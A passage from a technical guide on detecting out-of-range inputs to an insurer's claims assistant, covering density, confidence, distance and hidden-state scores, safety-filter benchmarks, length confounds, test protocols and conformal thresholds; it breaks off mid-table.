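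One reason is that the densest point of a distribution can be quite unlike a typical sample. For example, if an image consists of 3,072 independent values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density is highest when every value is 0, which gives a blank image. Yet nearly all random samples lie about 55 units from that point. An unfamiliar image with little variation can likewise get a high density. Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect in a simplified version of Glow partly to the means and variances of the two datasets.

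Li and colleagues, whose test with dogs had an AUROC of only 0.537, make the more basic point that p(x) alone doesn't determine the probability that x comes from another distribution. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on the ratio p(x|OOD) / p(x). In their example, familiar values have mean 0 and unfamiliar ones have mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar values gives −2 and 2 the same score, although 2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A model that wrongly put the mean far below 0 would score higher values as more suspicious and reach about 0.92, so a worse model of the familiar data can be a better detector.

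Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that a likelihood ratio is the principled score. It requires a second density model, q(x), for the other inputs that might arrive:

s(x) = log q(x) − log p(x)

The insurer could fit q(x) to old letters from its commercial department. The bakery letter should then score high, because it is more typical of commercial claims than of household ones. But this only helps with the kinds of unusual inputs that q(x) represents reasonably well, so commercial letters would help little with the beehive letter.

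### The model's own confidence

A classifier's output can also supply a range score. For each class c the classifier computes a number f_c, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_c = exp(f_c) / Σ exp(f_c′)

The maximum softmax probability is the largest probability a classifier gives to any class, and 1 minus that value serves as a range score. Another score is energy, −log Σ exp(f_c), where f_c is the logit for class c. Suppose a classifier gives "pay", "query" and "refuse" logits of 4, 1 and 0 for one claim and 10, 7 and 6 for another. The highest probability is 0.94 for both claims because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Energy also depends on their overall size, so it is −4.1 for the first claim and −10.1 for the second. The higher energy makes the first claim look less familiar.

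These scores need a stored reference set only for choosing a threshold. The model has to run before the system can complete the check, but the system can still withhold the answer. The insurer would also need a way to get comparable numbers from a language model.

*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) proves that a classifier's confidence can be uninformative far from the data. The result covers classifiers built from rectified linear units, a common component that replaces negative values with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a fixed linear function of the input. If one feature keeps growing, the input eventually enters a region it never leaves. There the logits go to plus or minus infinity and, under mild conditions, the softmax probabilities approach fixed values.

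A claim for £10 billion might therefore get the same confidence as a claim for £10 million, and that confidence could be high. The energy score may do even worse, because a growing top logit makes the larger claim look more familiar. Ulmer and Cinà also show that averaging over several networks does not remove the problem. A simple limit on the amount would flag both claims.

### The wrong question

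Li and colleagues argue that a classifier trained only on familiar classes is unsuited to deciding whether an input comes from another distribution. Distance scores measure how unusual the classifier's features are, and confidence scores measure the uncertainty between the familiar labels. An unfamiliar input can have ordinary features and get a confident label, as the dogs did when the classifier was trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks.

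A familiar input can also leave a classifier unsure. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is defensible. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with images of unfamiliar classes, confidence scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 image models, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. Similarly, a household claim on the borderline between "pay" and "query" could look more suspicious to the insurer than the bakery's apparently simple burst-pipe claim.

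They found the same weakness in a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With confidence scores, over 90% of the examples from each of two other datasets passed the 95% threshold. However, one of those datasets has the same task and the same three labels, so accepting its examples may do little harm.

For distance scores, Li and colleagues separated errors caused by the features from errors caused by the score. They trained a linear classifier on labelled features from both familiar and unfamiliar images to measure how much information the features contained. Even this classifier could not fully separate familiar from unfamiliar images in the harder sets. A more flexible classifier might do somewhat better, but no score can detect a difference that the features don't contain.

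The remaining error came largely from irrelevant features. When Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to select the most relevant feature directions, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by over 10 percentage points on average. A real check can't select directions this way unless it is known in advance which unfamiliar inputs it will receive. The directions that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images lowered the AUROC on sets of textures and of plants and animals. Likewise, features that separate shops from homes may be useless for spotting a beehive.

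The usual remedies helped only in some cases. One classifier of keyboards and porcupines was given an "anything else" class, trained on cups and skyscrapers. It correctly put bottles and cans in that class, but not hamsters. Training a network to be unsure about unfamiliar images made it over 10% less accurate on altered versions of familiar ones. Larger models trained on more data did better. But even with the largest model's features, the linear classifier trained on labelled examples was more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult set of images. Li and colleagues attribute this error to features that are indistinguishable between familiar and unfamiliar images.

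They recommend deciding first whether the system should detect a change or handle it. For example, a model that can learn to read handwriting shouldn't reject it merely for being different. For detection, they favor methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from another distribution. They accept an "anything else" class if its examples represent the other inputs the model will receive, and find that training on many classes generally helps.

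The critique applies most strongly to features from a classifier that learned only the in-range classes. The insurer can use an embedding network trained on many kinds of text, including text about shops. Its features are less likely to omit the difference between a bakery and a flat. Irrelevant features remain a problem, because an embedding also reflects tone, length and vocabulary, and any of these may outweigh the one sentence that mentions the bakery.

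### Later comparisons and a contaminated test

More recent experiments show that simple scores can still work well, though no single score is best in every case. Balachandran tested Mahalanobis distance on the features of an image classifier, using the two datasets on which Glow had failed. The distance separated house numbers from familiar photographs with an AUROC of 0.999. For a language model trained on the sentiment of film reviews, it separated newsgroup posts from reviews with an AUROC of 0.927.

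*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared many scores on two kinds of image network. In convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best on inputs close to the training data, but scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as inputs moved further away. In vision transformers, the leading scores mostly measured how poorly an image's features fitted the main patterns in the training features. Simple probability scores were best at finding ordinary classification errors.

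They also used eight measurements of a network's features to predict which scores would suit it, without any unfamiliar images. When they learned the rule on one convolutional design and applied it to another, the chosen shortlist came closer to the best available score than any single fixed choice did, shrinking the gap by 55–80%. This is some evidence against the claim that nobody can choose a score well without knowing what inputs will arrive, but the networks classified small images, and the rule may not work for letters.

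Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also cite Krumpl and colleagues, who tested 21 scores on 56 versions of one ImageNet network and found that none was best overall. Results on medical and industrial benchmarks are similar. According to *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026), many scores perform very differently outside the settings researchers developed them for.

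Some poor results come from faulty tests. Balachandran tested a detector on a benchmark of scanned documents and got an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance. The detector measured how a model's internal values changed when parts of the model were switched off. The benchmark labeled memos as unfamiliar, but the model had trained on memos, and the detector's reference set contained them. The detector correctly scored the memos as familiar, and the test counted those scores as errors.

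Balachandran retrained the model without memos and removed them from the reference set. AUROC rose to 0.911 for the detector, from 0.555 to 0.937 for Mahalanobis distance, and from 0.634 to 0.924 for nearest-neighbour distance. The insurer could make the same mistake by testing the check on its fire claims while they are still in the reference set.

This correction doesn't resolve the critique by Li and colleagues. Balachandran developed a test for such contamination and applied it to 24 standard pairs of image datasets. It flagged one pair, which is difficult even without contamination. In clean tests, a classifier given labelled examples of the unfamiliar inputs usually still beat every score that lacked them. The gap was widest for newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, where the best score reached 0.595 and the classifier reached 0.882. Balachandran's paper is a single-author preprint, but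 this result agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that the features often contain information that scores without such examples can't use.

### Choosing a score

Range rules and Mahalanobis distance suit a small table of measurements and are easy to explain to a reviewer. The insurer should take logarithms of skewed features, such as the amount claimed, before computing distances. For letters and photographs, a nearest-neighbour score on a broadly trained embedding is a sensible start, and Mahalanobis distance on embeddings scaled to equal length is an alternative. Confidence scores are easy to add if the system exposes its logits, but they are better suited to finding likely mistakes on familiar inputs.

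The number of validation cases limits how complex the score can be. With 2,000 claims, the insurer can reasonably estimate a covariance matrix for 50 features, which has 1,275 distinct entries. For a full embedding, the insurer should reduce the number of features, use shrinkage or switch to nearest neighbours. A laboratory with 30 validated samples can do little more than apply range rules and look up the closest sample. Density estimates are worth trying only with a few features and many cases.

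The expected departures matter as well:

| Expected departure | Example | Score to try first |
|---|---|---|
| A value beyond the tested limits | A claim for £10 million | Range rule |
| Ordinary values in an odd combination | A large sum for very few items | Mahalanobis distance |
| Unfamiliar content of an unknown kind | A beehive | Distance to the k-th nearest case |
| A known kind, with past examples | Business claims | Likelihood ratio, or a classifier trained on the examples |

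The insurer can run several of these scores together, although each one adds false alarms. Combining them into a single number is less dependable. When Li and colleagues summed Mahalanobis distance and maximum softmax probability, the combined score did better for some models on textures but had no clear advantage on their other datasets.

Before settling on a score, the insurer should test it on its own claims. It can remove all 300 theft claims from the reference set, score them, and compare their scores with those of in-range claims also left out of the set. Repeating this for each type of loss shows which kinds of out-of-range claim the score misses. Old letters from the commercial department would make a harder and more realistic test, because many of them describe burst pipes and break-ins, as household claims do. The insurer should give most weight to the worst of these results, since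 a score with a high average result could still fail on business claims.

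## Detecting out-of-range inputs to a language model

How the insurer can score a claim letter depends on whether it runs the assistant itself or rents it from a supplier.

### What can be measured before the answer begins

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It processes the whole input before it produces the first token of its answer, so an input range check can use anything the model or a second network computes up to that point. The main options are text embeddings, the perplexity of the input and the model's hidden states. Detectors that use the finished response are output audits.

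Embeddings are the easiest to get because they come from a network separate from the assistant. The insurer can embed every letter on its own computers, whichever model writes the recommendations.

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, token by token. For an input of T tokens, the score is the average of

−log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

over every token after the first. Perplexity is the exponential of this average, so the two rank inputs in the same order. A garbled scan would have a high perplexity. The bakery letter probably would not, because it is a plain letter in ordinary English.

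Each layer of a model produces a hidden state for every token, which is a list of numbers that the layer passes to the next. Most language models process text from left to right, so the last token's hidden state can carry information about the whole input.

A user of a closed model, which runs only on its supplier's servers, can usually get just the first of these three. Suppliers generally don't release hidden states. Some return probabilities for the tokens the model writes, but seldom for the tokens in the input. The insurer can instead run a small open model beside the closed one and take perplexity and hidden states from that. These measurements reflect how the small model processes the letter, not how the assistant does, but a range check only needs to compare the letter with the validation claims. The insurer would have to test whether the substitute is good enough.

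The measurements detect different kinds of out-of-range input. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) compared several of them on a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, using texts of similar length. Distance to the nearest reference embeddings separated sports news from world news with an AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.539 for perplexity. Perplexity did somewhat better on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training, scoring 0.760 against 0.684 for embedding distance. On spam text messages, embedding distance scored 0.925 and perplexity 0.298. Perplexity therefore usually ranked spam as more normal than ordinary messages, perhaps because spam is more predictable than what people write to their friends.

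### Checking the evidence separately from the question

The claims assistant is always asked whether to pay, query or refuse a claim. Only the evidence varies, so a check on the question alone would never flag anything, even when the evidence is out of range.

A claim may include an unfamiliar kind of document. For example, a customer who lives on a houseboat might report a burst pipe in the usual way but attach a 40-page report by a marine surveyor. If the system embeds the letter and the report as one text, the result will depend on how the embedding network handles length. Some networks ignore everything after a fixed number of tokens, so the report might not affect the score. In others, the report could outweigh the letter. The insurer should score each document against validation documents of the same type and flag the claim if any document is too unusual. More scores mean more false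 alarms, so the insurer has to set the thresholds to account for all the scores.

Retrieval systems, which search a collection for documents and give them to the model with the question, often return ordinary documents that lack the answer. Researchers ask whether such a system has given the model "sufficient context", meaning enough information to answer. A range score can't measure whether the context is sufficient. If the system retrieves last year's policy instead of this year's, every page will closely resemble the validation data.

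A sufficiency check must start with the facts the decision requires. For a theft claim, the assistant needs the date of the loss, the dates of cover, the limit for the stolen item and any exclusions. Ordinary software can check dates and limits held in database fields. For facts stated in prose, the insurer can ask a language model to quote the passage containing each one, then run a text search to confirm that the passage appears in the source document. Each new question needs its own list of required facts, because evidence that is sufficient for one question may be insufficient for another.

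A claim with missing evidence can still be in range. If the validation set included many thefts without receipts, and the assistant correctly recommended a query, then it can handle a missing receipt. The insurer should flag only the kinds of gaps it hasn't tested. To test the sufficiency check, it can take complete claims and replace the page containing the crucial fact with an irrelevant page of similar length. If it only deleted the page, a check could succeed by counting pages.

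Evidence can also be complete and plainly wrong. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six language models a workplace message thread in which four sources disagreed about a figure. In some versions, one source backed its estimate with an impossible statistic, such as a 95% confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400. When the models reviewed that claim alone, each identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. Even the best model identified a subtler flaw in a marketing claim only 23% of the time.

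The models mostly failed to use this ability when they had to combine the four sources into one estimate. When the source with the statistics disagreed with all the others, impossible statistics increased its influence about 74% as much as valid ones did. Pradhan and Goley also tested whether a linear readout of the hidden states of two open models could distinguish valid from impossible numbers. When the input contained only the claim, average separability was 0.87 and 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. When it contained all four sources, separability fell to 0.52 and 0.56.

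A check on the hidden state of the whole input can miss a fault that would be visible in one document on its own, which is another reason to check documents one at a time. Asking a model to look for problems is not enough, because the six models also criticized every valid claim they reviewed. They still couldn't reliably tell valid statistics from impossible ones when told exactly which statistical checks to make while combining the sources. Models that became more sceptical of impossible statistics also gave less weight to valid ones. Where the insurer can state a rule, such as that the items on a repair bill must add up to the total, a few lines of ordinary code are a better check.

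### A gate on the hidden states

If the insurer runs an open model, it can train a range check on the hidden states. SCOPE, the gate for unsupported requests that Li and colleagues published in June 2026, works as follows:

1. Divide the in-range requests into 70% for training, 10% for setting the threshold and 20% for testing. Collect some out-of-range requests as well, and use 70% of them for training and 30% for choosing a layer. Keep the out-of-range requests for the final test apart from all of these.
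2. Run the language model once over each training request and save the last token's hidden state at every layer.
3. At each layer, train a linear readout to tell the two groups apart.
4. Choose the layer whose readout has the highest AUROC on the development data.
5. Freeze the model, the layer and the readout, and set a threshold using only the in-range calibration requests.

The readout at layer ℓ computes

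s(x) = σ(w · z(x) + b)

where z(x) is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, b is a constant and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training chooses w and b, and leaves the language model unchanged. Li and colleagues search every layer because the last one isn't necessarily the best. Information about the topic of a request may be clearer in the middle of the network than near the output, where it can become mixed up with other signals.

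The gate adds very little running time. In a timing test, one pass of the base model took 9.6 milliseconds. The linear readout added 1.5% to that, and Mahalanobis distance added 3.6%. These figures exclude the search for a layer, which happens once before the service starts.

The gate did best in most settings of the detector comparison on Llama 2 7B. Two tests used digital assistant requests from the CLINC150 dataset. Banking was the supported domain in one and travel in the other. The gate separated supported from unsupported requests almost perfectly in both. Mahalanobis distance had AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.86, and the energy score, which uses the model's output logits, had 0.89 and 0.92. Catching 95% of the unsupported requests with the energy score would have meant wrongly rejecting about half of the supported ones. Mahalanobis distance had a slightly higher AUROC than the gate on newsgroup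 posts (0.9997 against 0.9858).

Unlike the standard scores, the gate had learned from examples of unsupported requests, but this only partly explains its success. Li and colleagues also tested a simpler score that used the same kind of examples but measured only how far a request lay along the line between the average hidden states of supported and unsupported requests. On the 77 types of banking request, the simpler score reached an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.96 for the full readout.

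### Six tests of the boundary

Li and colleagues then tested the approach on six kinds of boundary, trying several scores on the chosen layer's hidden states. They set the threshold to reject about 5% of in-range requests. Each cell below gives the AUROC, followed by the share of the new texts that the score flagged.

| In-range texts | New texts | Linear readout | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbours |
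|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | German–English translation data | 1.00, 100% | 1.00, 100% | 0.99, 98% |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from a reasoning task | 0.75, 40% | 0.84, 0% | 0.80, 0% |
| Travel requests | Banking requests | 0.98, 94% | 0.99, 92% | 0.94, 67% |
| 38 types of banking request | 39 other types of banking request | 0.45, 4% | 0.70, 18% | 0.60, 9% |
| The same 38 types | Paraphrases of supported requests | 0.60, 13% | 1.00, 100% | 0.95, 73% |
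| Film reviews | More film reviews | 0.50, 6% | 0.50, 5% | 0.50, 5% |

Every score in the table easily detected inputs on distant topics. The last row is a control with nothing to detect, and the scores flagged about 5% of the new reviews, as expected.

The newsgroup row shows that a check can have a high AUROC and still catch no out-of-range inputs. Mahalanobis distance ranked the new texts above the newsgroup posts 84% of the time but flagged none of the new texts. This can happen when a small share of the in-range inputs have extremely high scores. Suppose 5% of household claims score higher than every business claim, and the other 95% score lower than every business claim. The AUROC is 0.95, but a threshold that flags only 5% of household claims lies above all the business claims, so the check catches none of them. Newsgroup posts vary a great deal, and a few very odd ones could have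 had this effect.

The banking row is closest to the insurer's problem, because the bakery letter resembles the household claims as much as one banking request resembles another. If the check caught 4% of the insurer's out-of-range claims, it would find 8 of the 200 each month. At a 5% false alarm rate, it would also flag 490 of the 9,800 in-range claims. Mahalanobis distance would find 36 of the 200 if it caught 18%.

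If the service should accept any wording, a detector should flag few requests in the paraphrase test. Li and colleagues had a language model reword 500 supported requests without changing what the customer wanted. Mahalanobis distance flagged all of them. If many of the insurer's customers started using chatbots to write their claim letters, a distance score might suddenly send nearly all of these letters for review, even though the claims were the same as before. The linear readout flagged only 13% of the paraphrases. It was trained to separate banking requests from newsgroup posts, and rewording a request doesn't make it look like a newsgroup post.

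### Two results for the same banking requests

The linear readout's AUROC on banking requests was 0.96 in the detector comparison but 0.45 in the boundary test, although both split the 77 request types into 38 supported and 39 unsupported. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference, but their other results narrow down the possible reasons.

The choice of language model is unlikely to be the main reason the results differ between the comparison and the boundary test. The banking boundary was much harder than the broader ones across the seven models tested, including Llama 2 7B. The requests don't seem harder in the boundary test either, since Mahalanobis distance scored 0.70 there and 0.67 in the comparison. Unlike the linear readout, Mahalanobis distance doesn't learn from out-of-range examples.

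The most likely reason is therefore that the readouts learned from different examples. A readout trained on some unsupported banking requests should recognize others of the same types, while one trained on different material may have learned a distinction that doesn't help with them. Li and colleagues interpret the boundary tests similarly, as measuring whether the new boundary matches the one learned in development. However, their summary of the tests lists unsupported banking requests as the training examples for this boundary too, which is hard to reconcile with a result below chance. The explanation is still an inference from the pattern of results.

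The insurer would be safest treating 0.96 as an indication of how well a readout can perform on kinds of request it has seen, and 0.45 as a warning that it may perform poorly on kinds it hasn't seen.

### Learning only from acceptable prompts

The opposite approach is to learn from in-range examples alone. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) applies this to safety. It argues that attackers will keep inventing new kinds of harmful prompt, so a filter should learn what acceptable prompts look like and flag anything that differs. Its method, T3, uses about 40,000 acceptable prompts from public collections and no harmful ones.

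T3 embeds each prompt with three networks. For each embedding it calculates four measures, all based on nearest neighbours:

- Precision and density start from a ball around each acceptable reference prompt, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour among the other reference prompts. Precision records whether the new prompt falls inside any of these balls, and density reflects how many of them it falls inside.
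- Recall and coverage start from a ball around the new prompt, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour among the other new prompts. Recall is the share of reference prompts inside this ball, and coverage records whether there are any.

This gives twelve numbers per prompt. T3 then models the values that acceptable prompts usually produce, and gives a new prompt a high score if its twelve numbers are unusual. Ganguly and colleagues tried two models, a mixture of bell curves and a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the acceptable examples.

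In the reported results, the better version of T3 wrongly flagged 2% of acceptable prompts when catching 95% of the offensive posts in a collection called OffensEval. At the same detection rate, DuoGuard, a safety classifier trained on harmful examples, wrongly flagged 75%. T3 also appeared to transfer well to specialized subjects. Without further training, it detected prompts that broke rules about computer code or human resources with AUROCs above 0.99. Across 14 languages, the one-class version's AUROC stayed between 0.977 and 0.982. It also reached an AUROC of about 0.90 with only 1,000 acceptable prompts as examples, which the insurer could supply.

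These tests don't establish that T3 recognizes harm. The acceptable prompts came from general collections of instructions to an assistant, while the harmful ones came from each benchmark. In OffensEval, the harmful texts are social media posts, so a detector of social media posts would also have scored well. Similarly, the tests on code and human resources compared forbidden requests with general prompts, not with permitted requests on the same subjects. A detector that flagged every unusual subject could have scored about the same.

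Results were weaker where the two groups were more alike. T3 trained on 3,500 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the kind that largely make up the OR-Bench benchmark, and then had to separate others like them from toxic prompts. When it caught 95% of the toxic prompts, it also flagged 22% to 25% of the harmless ones, compared with 15% for Llama Guard, a classifier trained on harmful examples. On BeaverTails and XSTest, two collections of harmful requests, T3 flagged 78% to 88% of the harmless prompts at the same detection rate.

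In another test, Ganguly and colleagues used replies people had preferred as the acceptable set and replies they had rejected as the harmful one. Every method performed about as well as chance. They attribute this to toxic language in the acceptable set, which made the two groups nearly identical. Bad examples in the acceptable set can keep a detector from flagging similar ones, as could happen if the insurer left fire claims in its reference set.

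Recall and coverage are also hard to use in a service that receives prompts one at a time, because they compare each new prompt with other new prompts. Without these two measures, the false alarm rate at 95% detection rose from under 2% to between 21% and 35% on four benchmarks. The insurer could score a day's letters together, but then each letter's score would depend on what else arrived that day, and rare departures could be harder to detect than common ones. If twenty bakeries wrote in, each of their letters would have close neighbours among the others, so the ball around each would be small and might contain no reference claims. A single bakery letter would have only household letters for neighbours, so the ball around it would be larger and more likely to contain reference claims, which would make the letter look ordinary.

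Ganguly and colleagues, who presented T3 at the machine-learning conference ICLR, report that it added less than 6% to running time, though the figure in their detailed measurements is 6.0%. They measured this while T3 monitored text as a language model generated it, checking about every 20 tokens, so much of the checking could overlap with the generation. A check on the input can't overlap in this way because it has to finish before the answer starts. The delay would hardly matter to an insurer that takes days to settle a claim, but it could in a live conversation.

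### Length as a hidden clue

Many detector tests compare texts that differ in length as well as in kind. In Saghir's collection of text messages, for example, spam was on average 2.3 times as long as ordinary messages. One score, based on how hidden states vary across tokens and layers, separated the two with an AUROC of 0.919. When Saghir compared only messages of similar length, the AUROC fell to 0.530. The same control lowered the score's AUROC on jailbreaks from 0.836 to 0.455.

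Saghir matched lengths by sorting the messages into bins by token count and drawing equal numbers of spam and ordinary messages from each bin. This left only 30% of the messages. The matched result covers only lengths found in both groups, so it doesn't show how well the score would work on very long spam.

Matching inputs by length can also raise a result. Another score, which tracks how an input's distance from the reference data changes from layer to layer, improved on spam from 0.528 to 0.805 because differences in length had been hiding a useful signal. A third score fell only slightly, from 0.890 to 0.828. Ranking the three scores by their unmatched results would have put them in the wrong order.

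Even if business claims are usually longer than household claims, the insurer can measure length without a neural network. A score that mostly measures length would also miss a short letter from a bakery and flag a long one from a householder.

### When unusual inputs look more normal

After matching input lengths, Saghir found that some distance scores ranked the unusual group as more normal than the reference group. The main score was a form of Mahalanobis distance, computed from nine features that summarize how hidden states change between layers. Hateful tweets should have scored higher than the non-hateful tweets used as the reference, but they scored lower more often than not (AUROC 0.444). The AUROC for toxic messages to a chatbot was 0.457, but its uncertainty range included 0.5, the value expected by chance.

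A linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both kinds, using the same nine features, reached 0.644 on the hateful tweets and 0.656 on the toxic messages. The features therefore contained some relevant information, but the distance score used them in a way that put the groups in the wrong order.

The cause lies in how distance combines the position of a group with its spread. For any group of inputs,

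average squared distance from the reference centre = squared distance between the two centres + spread of the group around its own centre

Suppose the insurer uses nine standardized, uncorrelated features. Each has a variance of 1 among household claims, so the average squared distance of household claims from their centre is 9. Suppose the business claims are centred one unit away but vary less, with a variance of 0.7 in each feature. Their average squared distance from the household centre is 1 + 9 × 0.7 = 7.3, so on average they lie closer to it than household claims do.

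A distance score could easily rank business claims as more normal than a typical household letter. Household letters range from a few lines about a bicycle to a long account of a fire, while business claims might be tightly clustered because they all come through a few brokers who use the same form.

Saghir measured how much the groups' centres and spreads each contributed to the difference in average squared distance from the reference centre. The hateful tweets' centre was slightly farther away than the ordinary tweets' centre, which added 0.38 to the difference, but their smaller spread subtracted 2.08, so the hateful tweets were closer on average. For spam, both contributions were positive, and distance ranked the groups correctly with an AUROC of 0.742.

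To test the role of spread more directly, Saghir moved the hateful tweets' feature values away from their own centre until their spread matched that of the ordinary tweets. This raised the AUROC from 0.444 to 0.545, and the same adjustment raised it from 0.457 to 0.572 for toxic messages. For spam, the adjustment reduced the spread and lowered the AUROC to 0.636. The adjustment isn't a practical remedy, because it requires knowing which inputs are unusual. It also doesn't always restore the right order, since a group can have a higher average even though most of its members rank lower. On online comments from another source, the AUROC rose only from 0.467 to 0.488, a change small enough to be due to chance.

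Saghir found no clear reversal in ten further evaluations, of which five were clearly above chance and five were inconclusive. Saghir's experiments used a particular set of features and small models, with up to 4 billion parameters, but reversal also occurs in other settings. When Ganguly and colleagues applied Mahalanobis distance to ordinary text embeddings, its AUROC was between 0.22 and 0.27 on four collections of harmful prompts, below the 0.5 expected by chance. They didn't test whether tight clusters caused this.

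Switching to nearest-neighbour distance doesn't necessarily help. On the toxic messages, Saghir's nearest-neighbour score on embeddings had an AUROC of 0.302, worse than the score it might have replaced. Reversing the score doesn't solve the problem either, because a version that caught hateful tweets would miss spam. To know whether to reverse it, the insurer would have to know in advance what kind of unusual claim was coming.

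### A test protocol

These results suggest how the insurer should test a detector before relying on it.

1. **Fix the score first.** Before looking at any test results, the insurer should write down the features, the reference set, the layer if there is one, and the direction of the score. If it chooses the direction afterwards, an AUROC of 0.30 turns into 0.70, and a detector that would have failed in use looks respectable.

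2. **Set the threshold on ordinary claims.** The insurer should choose a false alarm rate that its claims handlers can cope with and set the threshold on the calibration set. It should then run the check on fresh in-range claims, as in the control test with more film reviews. If the intended rate is 5% and the check flags 12% of them, something is wrong with the calibration or the claims have changed.

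3. **Match length.** The insurer can sort household and business letters into about ten bins by length, draw equal numbers of each from every bin that contains both, and repeat the draw several times. It should report the results with and without matching. It should also match other features that could give the answer away, such as the year of the letter or the software that scanned it. If all the business letters are old ones from the commercial department's archive, a detector could succeed by recognizing old letters.

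4. **Hold out whole kinds of departure.** A detector trained on letters from shops, offices and restaurants should face letters from farms, and the insurer should repeat this with each kind left out in turn. A random split would put bakeries in both the training and the test data, and would measure only how well the detector recognizes what it has already seen. The insurer still needs that figure for known kinds, but should report it separately.

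5. **Include harmless novelty.** The test should contain claims that look new but that the assistant handles correctly, such as reworded letters or clear scans. The insurer has to confirm first that the recommendations are right. The share of these claims that the detector flags is part of its cost, and AUROC figures for business claims won't reveal it.

6. **Report detection at the working false alarm rate.** The main result should be the share of each kind of out-of-range claim that the check flags at the threshold it will actually use. Each figure also needs a margin of error. If the check flags 60 of 100 business letters, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 70%.

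The insurer should put at least two crude alternatives through the same test: a word count, and a search for words such as "shop", "stock" and "takings". The search would have caught the bakery letter if the bakery's owner used any of them. If a detector built on hidden states can't beat that search on business claims, it is only worth using if it catches other out-of-range claims, such as those about beehives and houseboats.

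## Setting thresholds for slowing down and review

A range score only ranks claims, so the insurer still has to choose the score at which the system acts. That threshold depends on how many false alarms the claims department can tolerate, how rare out-of-range claims are, and what a mistake costs.

### A threshold from ranks

Suppose the insurer will accept a false alarm rate of 5%. It sets aside 999 in-range claims as a calibration set and scores each one against the reference set. The threshold τ is the 950th smallest score.

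This is because, if nothing distinguishes a new in-range claim from the 999 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. It exceeds the 950th smallest calibration score only if it lands in one of the top 50 places, which has a chance of 50/1,000, or 5%. This holds for any distribution of scores, though tied scores may make the chance lower.

For n calibration claims and a false alarm rate of α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

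k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. This is the threshold used in split conformal prediction, a method that Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out in full. "Split" means that the cases used to build the score are separate from the cases used to calibrate it. With a nearest-neighbour score, a calibration claim that was also in the reference set would be its own nearest neighbour, at a distance of zero. The threshold would come out far too low, and the check would flag many ordinary claims.

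The formula also gives a minimum size for the calibration set. With 18 claims and a rate of 5%, k is 19, but there are only 18 scores. The insurer needs at least 19 claims for a 5% rate and 99 for a 1% rate. A laboratory with 30 validated samples therefore cannot set a 1% threshold this way.

The insurer can take its calibration claims from outside the 2,000 validation claims, because it needs to know only that each one belongs in a validated cell, not whether the assistant would get it right. Claims handlers can draw recent letters at random and keep the in-range ones, which takes much less work than labelling the correct answers.

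### What the 5% covers

The argument from ranks requires the 999 calibration claims and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that the 1,000 claims were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from one unchanging distribution meet this condition, but claims from different seasons may not. If all the calibration claims arrived in summer, a January claim about frozen pipes may score higher than most of them even though it is in range, and the false alarm rate in January could be well above 5%. Sampling the calibration claims from a whole year reduces this risk.

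Even with exchangeable claims, 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the insurer might have drawn. It will draw one and use it for months. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe how the rate varies from one set to another. For independent claims without ties, it follows a Beta distribution, here Beta(50, 950), with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of

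√[α(1 − α) / (n + 2)] = √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,001) ≈ 0.0069

The false-alarm rate for a single calibration set therefore typically differs from 5% by about 0.7 percentage points, and about 19 sets in 20 give a rate between 3.7% and 6.4%. On 9,800 in-range claims, a difference of 0.7 points is 68 false alarms a month. An unlucky calibration set produces the same excess every month until the insurer replaces it. With only 99 calibration claims, the standard deviation would be 2.2 points. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) connects this result to statistical work on tolerance regions from the 1940s.

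Testing on fresh claims adds variation. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) describes the observed rate as a binomial variable whose probability is itself Beta-distributed. If the insurer tests the threshold on 200 fresh in-range claims, the binomial part alone has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, so an observed rate of 7% would not be unusual.

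An insurer can choose a slightly higher threshold to keep the false alarm rate within its limit for most calibration sets, rather than only on average. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to find such a threshold. With 999 claims, using the 959th smallest score instead of the 950th gives at least a 90% chance that the true false alarm rate is no higher than 5%.

None of this guarantees that the check will detect out-of-range claims, because the calibration set contains no such claims. If the insurer replaced the range score with a random number, the same procedure would still flag 5% of in-range claims, but it would also flag only 5% of out-of-range claims. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee detection either, as the newsgroup test by Li and colleagues showed, so the insurer has to test the check on out-of-range claims.

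### How many flags are correct

Suppose such tests show that the 5% threshold catches 90% of out-of-range claims. The insurer also considers a 1% threshold, the 990th smallest calibration score, which catches 60%. In a month with 9,800 in-range claims and 200 out-of-range ones, the expected results are:

| | 5% threshold | 1% threshold |
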